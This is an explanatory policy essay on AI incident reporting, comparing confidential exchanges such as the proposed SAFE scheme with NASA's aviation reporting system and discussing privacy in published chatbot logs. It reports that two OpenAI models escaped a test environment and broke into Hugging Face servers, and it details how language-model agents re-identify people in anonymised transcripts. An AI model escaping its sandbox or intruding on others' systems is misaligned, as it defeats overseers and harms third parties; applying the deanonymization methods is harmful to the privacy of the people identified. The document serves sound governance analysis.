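# Confidential incident reports, anonymised usage data and the case for public disclosure in AI governance

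## Who can see incident reports and usage data

Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn how those systems behave after release from incident reports and usage telemetry. Incident reports describe particular events in which a system failed or somebody misused it. Usage telemetry is the provider's record of users' conversations, their account data, and the tool calls a model makes to use other software, for instance to search the web or run a program. Incident reports are often not shared with the public, and companies usually publish telemetry only as totals or summaries. There are sound reasons for both practices, but they leave outsiders with little information. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) warned in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that harms could spread unaddressed as a result.

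Much of the argument concerns accountability, meaning that a company must explain its conduct to people who can judge it and impose consequences. Stein and colleagues separated accountability from learning as goals of incident reporting. A confidential report may be enough for learning, because engineers can fix a fault without outsiders knowing about it. It is much less useful to a customer deciding whether to stay or a legislator deciding whether the company needs new rules.

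### One incident report and one set of usage data

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what happened and has the usual parts of an incident report. Its timeline starts on August 5, when a routing error began sending some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26, and on August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the routing error far worse. Anthropic named the models and hardware involved. It attributed the poor answers to the routing error, a misconfiguration that could drop Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, and a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet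 4 model. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Reports of more serious events also identify who was harmed. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must tell the authorities about the harm, the affected parties, the timeline, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action.

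Outsiders almost never see raw usage data. In 2026 Anthropic tested a way of letting outside researchers study how people use Claude, working with a laboratory at Stanford University, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that Claude read roughly 250,000 conversations for each partner and answered the partner's questions about each one, such as what task the user was working on or how often the model corrected itself. Software grouped similar answers, Claude wrote a description of each group, and Anthropic dropped any group that fell below a minimum number of conversations or accounts. The researchers received the descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations themselves.

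### From the company outward

Six audiences might receive incident reports and usage data: the company itself, the parties affected by an incident, other companies, a regulator, vetted researchers, and the public. The information usually becomes less detailed at each step from the company to the public.

Even the company has an incomplete view. Anthropic's privacy controls restricted when its engineers could open users' conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, and Anthropic listed this among the reasons the 2025 bugs were hard to find. When one firm develops a model, a second hosts it and a third builds the application, each may hold a different part of the record. Stein and colleagues added that people can run openly released models on their own hardware, which makes it difficult for anyone to collect usage data at scale. Automatic monitoring also misses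 many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cited an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

People affected by an AI incident see its effects rather than its cause. Fortune (2026) reported that when Claude Code's performance declined again in 2026, some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three separate changes. Those users knew that something was wrong, but other affected people may not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks a person as unreliable, after which a lender refuses the loan. That person may never learn that an AI system was involved.

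Other companies sometimes need more technical detail than the victims do. Anthropic gave the engineers behind the faulty compiler a piece of code that reproduced the bug, which they needed for the repair but most customers would not have understood. Regulators receive some reports by law. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred, in most cases within 15 days. National authorities then notify the European Commission.

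Vetted researchers typically see more than the public does, in exchange for signing agreements and submitting to review. The 2026 pilot only partly fits this pattern, because Anthropic later published the same outputs its partners had received. Unlike the public, though, the partners had a say in the questions.

### Reasons for keeping the records back

The reasons for keeping incident reports confidential are candour, security, trade secrets and legal exposure. People who expect blame may report less and admit less, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven choices that shape a reporting system. A description of a weakness can help the next attacker. Reports can also reveal trade secrets, and Anthropic remarked in its postmortem that it does not usually share so much about its infrastructure. Finally,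 a report may later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The European Commission has tried to ease this worry. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The main reason for keeping usage data confidential is the privacy of users, who type personal matters into chatbots and expect them to stay private. Providers have methods for publishing usage data that reduce the risk of exposing anyone, though none removes it. Privacy is a reason to protect conversations and data about small groups of users, but hardly a reason to withhold a total, since nobody can identify a person from the fact that a service handled a billion sessions. Stein and colleagues, who listed figures that governments might request, thought that usage by sector, region or purpose could be commercially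 sensitive because it might show competitors gaps in the market. Their only reservations about total volume were that the figure is coarse and that a survey might suffice.

Incident reports are difficult to share mostly because the details that explain an event are often the ones that identify a person, a company or a weakness. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the transcript shows what the user disclosed and which questions the chatbot's replies left out, but it is also a record of the user's health. If a hospital had bought the chatbot, naming the hospital would help its other patients but embarrass the hospital. When a user gets around a model's safeguards, the exact wording explains the failure but also lets other people repeat it.

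Anthropic encountered the last of these problems in its pilot. It shared most of the groups that described misuse but redacted those that described how users had bypassed the safeguards. These redactions and its other removals took out 1.8% to 3.33% of the groups it reviewed for each partner, covering 2.96% to 4.28% of the conversations. The figures exclude one Oxford question, which Anthropic withdrew entirely because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading answers. The redacted groups were a small share, but they contained much of what a researcher would need to learn how the safeguards fail.

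### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions and public databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not count near misses as AI incidents. Its definition, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes near misses as "AI hazards", a term that covers any event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

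The EU AI Act does not define "incident" and requires reporting only for a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: a death or serious harm to health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses and many ordinary failures. For example, the European Commission lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, but such a drop is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four results. American state laws use the term "critical safety incident" for the narrow class of events that developers of the most capable models must report.

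The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, counts near misses, but its editors apply the idea strictly. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask for a specific event and a chain of causes that could readily have led to harm if something outside the system had not intervened. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, and neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on.

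The same event can therefore be classified in three ways. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee steps in just before the victim sends money. The database would record this as an incident and the OECD would class it as a hazard, while the EU's definition would not cover it. Even with an agreed definition, people would still have to decide how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues asked whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many, and how to count a harm that one model spreads across many people. Claude's routing error could be a single incident, or one for every user who got a bad answer.

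Public databases also depend on someone, mostly the press, making the event public. The OECD's monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and neither. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the yield as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, and states that these are likely only a subset of what happens. The AI Incident Database also draws on public documents, and it includes allegations without a ruling on every factual claim. If a company reports an event in confidence, or tells nobody, neither collection will include it unless it becomes public some other way.

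### Counting incidents and counting uses

Judging how risky a system is requires the incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the number of uses, so even a complete list of incidents is not enough without usage data. If a company discloses three incidents in a year, the rate could be three per million sessions or three per billion, depending on how much people used its system. Trends in incident counts can mislead for the same reason. If incidents double while use quadruples, the risk per session halves.

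Outsiders may know neither the number of incidents nor the number of sessions, and the two uncertainties multiply. If the three known incidents could be all of them or only a tenth, and the number of sessions could be anywhere from a million to a billion, then the rate could be as low as three per billion or as high as thirty per million. That is a ten-thousandfold range, wide enough to include both a very safe product and one that a regulator might want to withdraw.

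Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where press-based incident counts can be checked against official records. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's figures from January 2019 to February 2025 with the AI Incident Database's press-based count of self-driving incidents. The database never showed more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.199. Some of the mismatch arises because the two sources cover different events. Minor collisions, such as a scraped bumper, enter the state's files but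 seldom make the news, and the database includes a few events from outside California. Even so, someone following only the press-based count would have missed most of the turning points in the official one.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles drifted downward. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274), but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage figures. Abraham and colleagues knew of no other part of the AI industry with both mandatory incident reports and a measure of use.

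Outsiders may learn what share of a chatbot's requests an error affected, but not how many. Anthropic reported in a 2025 postmortem that a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The company did not give the number of requests, so readers cannot tell whether the error led to thousands of bad answers or millions.

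## The case for keeping incident reports confidential

Any count of AI incidents depends on people being willing to report them. Defenders of confidentiality argue that publishing reports would lead engineers and companies to report fewer incidents and describe them less frankly. Their usual example is American aviation, where pilots and others have filed more than 2.3 million reports of mistakes and hazards with a government agency that promises not to reveal who they are.

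### Four arguments for confidentiality

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will report less if they fear the consequences. A voluntary report takes time and may bring a fine, a lawsuit or bad press, while most of the benefit goes to others who avoid the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the largest developers (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), makes this case in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It argues that the value of sharing safety information "erodes quickly if participants fear" regulatory penalties, competitive harm or legal liability. It wants voluntary sharing kept separate from legal reporting duties, because companies would share less if telling other firms about a weakness could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum would also leave most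 near misses to voluntary channels, partly because a broad legal duty could bury serious reports under trivial ones.

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information confidentially with one another about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much the confidentiality achieved.

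An incident report could help the next attacker, which is a good reason to delay publishing it until the flaw can be fixed. This is a weaker reason to keep the report secret permanently, although some flaws in AI models may take far longer to fix than ordinary software bugs.

The risk of exposing trade secrets or personal data is especially high when a report concerns an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by using other software. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's messages, its reasoning, what it read from and wrote to memory, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Such a record could easily contain a company's code or its customers' data. An attacker might even target a system subject to mandatory reporting in the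 hope that the report would reveal confidential information. Publishing only totals would not entirely remove the risk, because a competitor could file carefully designed reports and compare them with the totals to learn about another company's incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warned that companies worried about their intellectual property may under-report, and cited the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

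Finally, candid companies may look worse than silent ones. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, and publishing them all will make its products seem more dangerous. OpenAI ran this risk in September 2026, when it published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The headline of Wheatley's (2026) news report, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, also mentioned "six more worrying incidents". A rival that kept its incidents to itself would have avoided that headline. Legally requiring every developer to publish would reduce the disadvantage but not remove it, because developers that barely look would still have fewer incidents to report.

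### How NASA handles a pilot's report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, no system existed for passing such details to pilots elsewhere.

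The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to run the programme because it expected people to be reluctant to confide in the agency that could punish them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA giving this reason. NASA began operating the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), in April 1976.

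Anyone involved in aviation can file a report with NASA, which received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of these, other civilian pilots 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent most of the others that NASA could assign to a profession. Many reports describe events that outsiders would hardly notice. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, described filing one after clipping the corner of a controlled zone in California. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. The mistake had no consequences, but the same confusion could have been dangerous on another day.

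The report goes to NASA online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read it within five working days to decide how urgent it is, and staff combine several reports of one event into a single record. NASA knows at first who the reporter is, so an analyst can phone to clear up a point. This makes the record more useful than one built from anonymous tips.

The analysts then remove information that could identify the reporter, including names and, according to NASA (2021), the airline and revealing details of the flight. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address and the date of receipt, as proof of filing. After the analysis, it destroys the paper and electronic copies of the original report. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the system's analysts, researchers and managers from ongoing employment with the FAA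 or an airline.

In return for filing, the reporter gets a limited form of immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
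- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The promise of confidentiality also excludes accidents and crimes. If somebody reports one to ASRS, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's identity attached. NASA (2023) states that the FAA will not use qualifying reports, or information derived from them, for discipline. But the FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere, and Air Facts Journal points out that it usually has other information about the incident.

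NASA publishes much of what it learns, which is the most important point for the argument about AI. Its analysts choose the reports that merit full study and enter them, without identifying details, in a database that anyone can search. People have run more than 420,000 searches since it went online in 2006. NASA staff have also searched the records on request, in one case for CBS News, which wanted incidents involving hazardous materials. A free monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, has printed excerpts from the reports since 1979 and now gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

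NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard. It cannot order them to act, but some do. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport replied that the area met the standards but that it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for part of the taxiway.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps the reporter's identity secret but makes many of the reports public. Its record supports protecting people who report, but gives little support to a closed exchange in which only members learn what went wrong.

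### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most developed attempt to copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for AI. It followed a series of break-ins by AI agents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Six days later, a group of technology companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed SAFE on August 4.

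SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance had grown from roughly two dozen founding members to more than 120. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the guidelines. Other members included Microsoft and Amazon, as well as large users of software such as Visa and BlackRock. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop some of the most capable models, had not joined, even though models from one of these companies had broken into Hugging Face.

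The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the alliance, cited ASRS as a precedent in its announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would aim for shared learning rather than blame. It would collect reports in confidence, look for failures that recur across companies, and recommend controls. It might also publish tests and rules for detecting attacks, which any company could reuse.

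According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would have to report certain near misses too. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not remove the duty to report. Members would also have to keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used.

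Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give the proposed deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send an initial confidential report to the exchange |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

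The fourth deadline makes SAFE more open than the term "confidential exchange" suggests. NASA, by contrast, never asks an airline to publish an account of its own incidents. But the exceptions are broad. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that had not finished repairing a fault could cite security, and one that expected a lawsuit could cite legal constraints. Serious incidents often involve both, so companies might publish less about the incidents that matter most to outsiders.

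Government agencies could take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation promised that SAFE would be neutral, with no single vendor or part of the industry in control. In CircleID, Accascina welcomed the project but objected that it had no equivalent of NASA, a public institution with no commercial interest in the reports and no power to punish. SAFE would help decide what counts as an AI incident and what evidence matters. Accascina considered these governance tasks, and thought that companies close to the leading AI markets would naturally perform them with their own concerns in mind.

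SAFE also offers no immunity. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as providing that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had kept for the exchange. This is almost the reverse of NASA's practice of destroying the original reports. Instead of immunity, the alliance is relying on the habits of cybersecurity firms, which already exchange information about attacks. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". If companies do report freely on those terms, fear of liability deters reporting less than advocates of confidentiality usually assume.

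It is not yet possible to tell. In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The Linux Foundation's November newsletter (2026) did not include SAFE in its summary of the month's biggest announcements.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

The first problem with the comparison is that ASRS excludes accidents. Its analysts also work from what people write and say, not from recorders. Yet the Linux Foundation described ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to "flight accidents", and Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as its flight recorder. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It uses flight recorders where they exist, and its published reports identify the airline.

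American aviation has a confidential channel for lesser events and public investigations for accidents. SAFE would put both into one exchange. The break-in at Hugging Face had a real victim and is more like an accident than like Accascina brushing the edge of a controlled zone. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, comes closer to the aviation model. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, it would also bring near misses into the mandatory system.

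Reports are harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers. NASA (2013) estimated that about 1.14 million people could file an ASRS report. Once NASA removes the pilot's name, the airline and the flight details, thousands of people could have written the report. The Frontier Model Forum has six members. If a report described a developer's agents escaping a cybersecurity test and attacking a company that hosts models, anyone who followed the news would know the developer was OpenAI, even with every name removed.

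Pustozerova and colleagues suggested replacing narratives with categories broad enough to each hold a sufficient number of reports. With six developers, many categories would hold one report or none, and broader ones might reveal little about what happened. The method should work better for businesses that use AI, because there are far more of them. A report that a bank's customer-service agent had revealed account details could come from any of hundreds of banks.

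ASRS and SAFE also rely on different kinds of reporter. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, and may describe the airline's faults as well as their own. Under SAFE the reporter would be an organisation, which could take legal advice before deciding how to describe an event. Protecting an engineer who reports a mistake therefore differs from protecting the employer, and the evidence from ASRS mostly concerns individuals.

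The FAA has a separate programme for companies, set out in its *AC 00-58C* (2024). An airline that discovers its own violation reports it directly to the FAA, normally before the agency finds out by other means. The airline must stop the violation and make a lasting fix, and in exchange the FAA forgoes a civil penalty. The FAA therefore knows which company broke which rule and can check the fix.

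Some proposals for AI companies would go further than the ASRS waiver, which covers only the FAA's own penalties and does not stop a passenger from suing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, suggests that regulation could protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Depending on how legislators wrote it, such a rule might affect whether people harmed by an AI system could sue. The paper also proposes an incentive that requires no immunity, in which developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

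Lawmakers might be reluctant to offer companies immunity in any case. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article on CircleID, thought it would be hard to win support for the idea after the summer's disclosures. Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft does whether or not the pilot files a report. A pilot who has strayed into a controlled zone therefore has reason to file for protection, knowing that the FAA may hear of it anyway. A company has less to gain from reporting if it alone holds the records of its agent's behaviour.

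Outsiders do sometimes notice incidents. According to Flores, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI's announcement. But Hugging Face could see it only because the models had entered its systems. If the models had misbehaved only within OpenAI's network, no outsider could have reported it. A confidential channel for AI would probably need some independent check on what companies leave out. Radar and air traffic controllers provide that check for ASRS, though they are not part of it.

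### Evidence from other industries

The growth of ASRS is the most familiar evidence that confidentiality produces candour, but the number of reports depends heavily on things other than trust. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Since 1976, flying has grown, online forms have made filing easier, and NASA has begun to receive reports electronically from programmes that airlines run for their own staff. When the pandemic cut air traffic in 2020, the year's reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, although the confidentiality rules had not changed. There is also no parallel American system without confidentiality to compare ASRS with.

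The figures also do not show how many crashes ASRS has prevented. NASA acknowledges that this number is unknowable, but it credits the system with contributing to specific changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

An older policy came closer to a natural experiment. *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that quotes the FAA's chronology, records that the agency introduced immunity for airmen who reported near midair collisions on January 1, 1968, to get fuller reports, and ended it on December 31, 1971. Comparing the number of reports before, during and after those four years could help show how immunity affects reporting. It would show much less about the effect of publicity, because a reporter can have immunity whether or not anyone publishes the report.

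Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and other aviation staff to report certain safety events and lets them report others voluntarily. Authorities and employers must protect reporters' identities. The regulation also establishes a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Pustozerova and colleagues cited the regulation as proof that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the reporter, and proposed something similar for the EU AI Act. The regulation weakens the claim that reporting has to be voluntary to be candid, but it does not establish that leniency increases reporting, since staff also have a legal duty to report.

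Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, compared reporting systems in several industries and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommended combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and submissions from the public, because each misses incidents that another may catch.

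When a regulator keeps reports to itself, the public can be left unaware of the scale of a problem, as happened with medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA normally posts the reports in a public database. For about two decades, however, under a system called alternative summary reporting, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems to a database that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that this database had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. In 2016 the public database contained fewer than 100 reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the closed one contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the system in 2019 and released the old records,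 which covered about 5.7 million incidents.

A defender of confidentiality might argue that manufacturers reported so many incidents because nobody outside the FDA would see the reports. We cannot tell from the numbers whether this is true, because manufacturers had to report the incidents anyway and a summary took less work than thousands of separate reports. The harm from secrecy is easier to establish. A surgeon who consulted the public database in 2016 would have greatly underestimated how often staplers malfunctioned. The FDA had the information, but people who did not know the reports existed could not hold it to account for its response.

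Crash reports for automated driving are only partly public. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The agency publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. For years Tesla's public entries had a notice of confidential business information in place of the description, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, generally let the agency publish its descriptions. Readers could count Tesla's reported crashes but learn little about their causes.

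The agency's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. Dixon and Frase put the number of reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot at more than 736 by 2023. These totals show that companies keep reporting when the law requires it, even though the public will see the numbers. They also illustrate the problem of candid companies looking worse. Many Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, so Tesla learns of crashes that a company without such a connection might never hear about. For that reason, the agency warned against using the totals to compare manufacturers. The missing mileage figures made comparison even harder.

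No published study appears to isolate the effect of publicity on reporting. The systems described here differ in whether the law requires reports, whether reporters face penalties, how much work a report takes and what the public can see. A proper test would change only what the public can see. The FDA may have unintentionally come close to such a test when it replaced alternative summary reporting with a programme that also accepts summaries but publishes them. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the newer programme covers only malfunctions, while the older one also accepted some reports of injuries.

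## The case for publishing usage data only in aggregate

Defenders of aggregation argue that providers should publish only totals and summaries of large groups, because users never agreed to publication and removing names from a conversation often fails to hide who wrote it. Unlike people who file incident reports, people who ask a chatbot about a rash, a divorce or a quarrel with a manager do not decide what goes into the provider's record of the conversation.

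*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude. The company's privacy policy allows it to analyse these conversations in aggregated and anonymised form, but that does not amount to permission to publish them. In an automated check of 5,000 raw conversations, about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. Conversations also describe relatives, patients and colleagues who may never have used the chatbot or accepted its privacy policy.

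### Personal data in WildChat

WildChat is a popular public collection of chatbot conversations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. The researchers masked the personal details that software could detect, and later removed some users' data at their request. Even so, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, warns that the conversations often contain "personal, private, and/or identifiable information". Removal on request helps only people who realise what they disclosed, and it does not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

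WildChat also includes each user's country and state and a hash of their IP address, a code that stays the same as long as the address does. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses these fields to link conversations that might come from one person. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* also links chats when one person seems to be using several addresses. The researchers did not try to identify anyone, but someone with worse intentions could link conversations the same way, and a hundred conversations reveal far more about a person than one. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) uses WildChat and other chat logs to measure how well an attacker can tell which anonymous prompts came from the same user.

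Software finds names and phone numbers fairly easily, but has more trouble with facts that identify somebody only in combination. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an attempt to anonymise chats that participants in an experiment had agreed to share. One participant had become an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a leadership role in industry in early 2023. Even with placeholders for the course topic and the company, a former student could probably recognise that career.

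Writing style and subject matter also reveal personal details. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports an experiment on chat logs stripped of names and every explicit statement about the user's demographics. A language model could still infer the user's country (F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) and gender (0.76), usually from the first 5% of the person's messages. Country and gender do not identify anyone by themselves, but they shorten the list of candidates.

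Public conversations have benefits that would be hard to get from a table of totals. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction. A provider could have published that share as a total. But Gupta and colleagues also found users who repeatedly asked for variations of the same story, sometimes for months, which they could see only by following individual users across conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* points out that without public collections like WildChat, this information would stay inside for-profit companies.

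### Re-identification by language models

Re-identification usually works by combining facts that look harmless on their own. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about 87% of Americans. Matching ordinary text against other records is harder than matching a table of birth dates, and used to take a skilled investigator hours per person, but language models that can search the web now do it quickly and cheaply.

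On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their work, including 125 with scientists. Claude had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Within a day, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told the company that some of the scientists were identifiable. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li had a model search the web for publications that matched the research described in 24 of the interviews. The model found the right work for six. Some were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

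Identification could have harmed interviewees who had criticised collaborators, admitted to weak technical skills or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised those who wanted anonymity not to share identifying information. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interview script for the general workforce included the assurance that answers "won't be personally attributed to you". A participant could agree to publication on those terms without expecting that a four-minute search might reveal their name.

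Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested their AI agent on 33 of the same scientists and judged that it had correctly identified nine and misidentified two. They could not be certain, because nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the right answers. They then tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities could be checked because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After software had removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. The researchers cautioned that these users were easier to find than most people, since they had never tried to hide.

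Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. To test models against known answers, they then created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The five best models each identified the person behind 47% to 48% of these interviews. Masking names of people, places and organisations helped little: in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, 85.3% could still be identified by at least one model. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but would also make the data useless for many kinds of research.

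An attacker also needs to know which guesses to trust. When Wen and Li kept only the answers in which a model expressed high confidence, the six strongest models that could search the web were right 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could therefore run thousands of transcripts through a model, discard the doubtful results and keep a mostly correct list of names.

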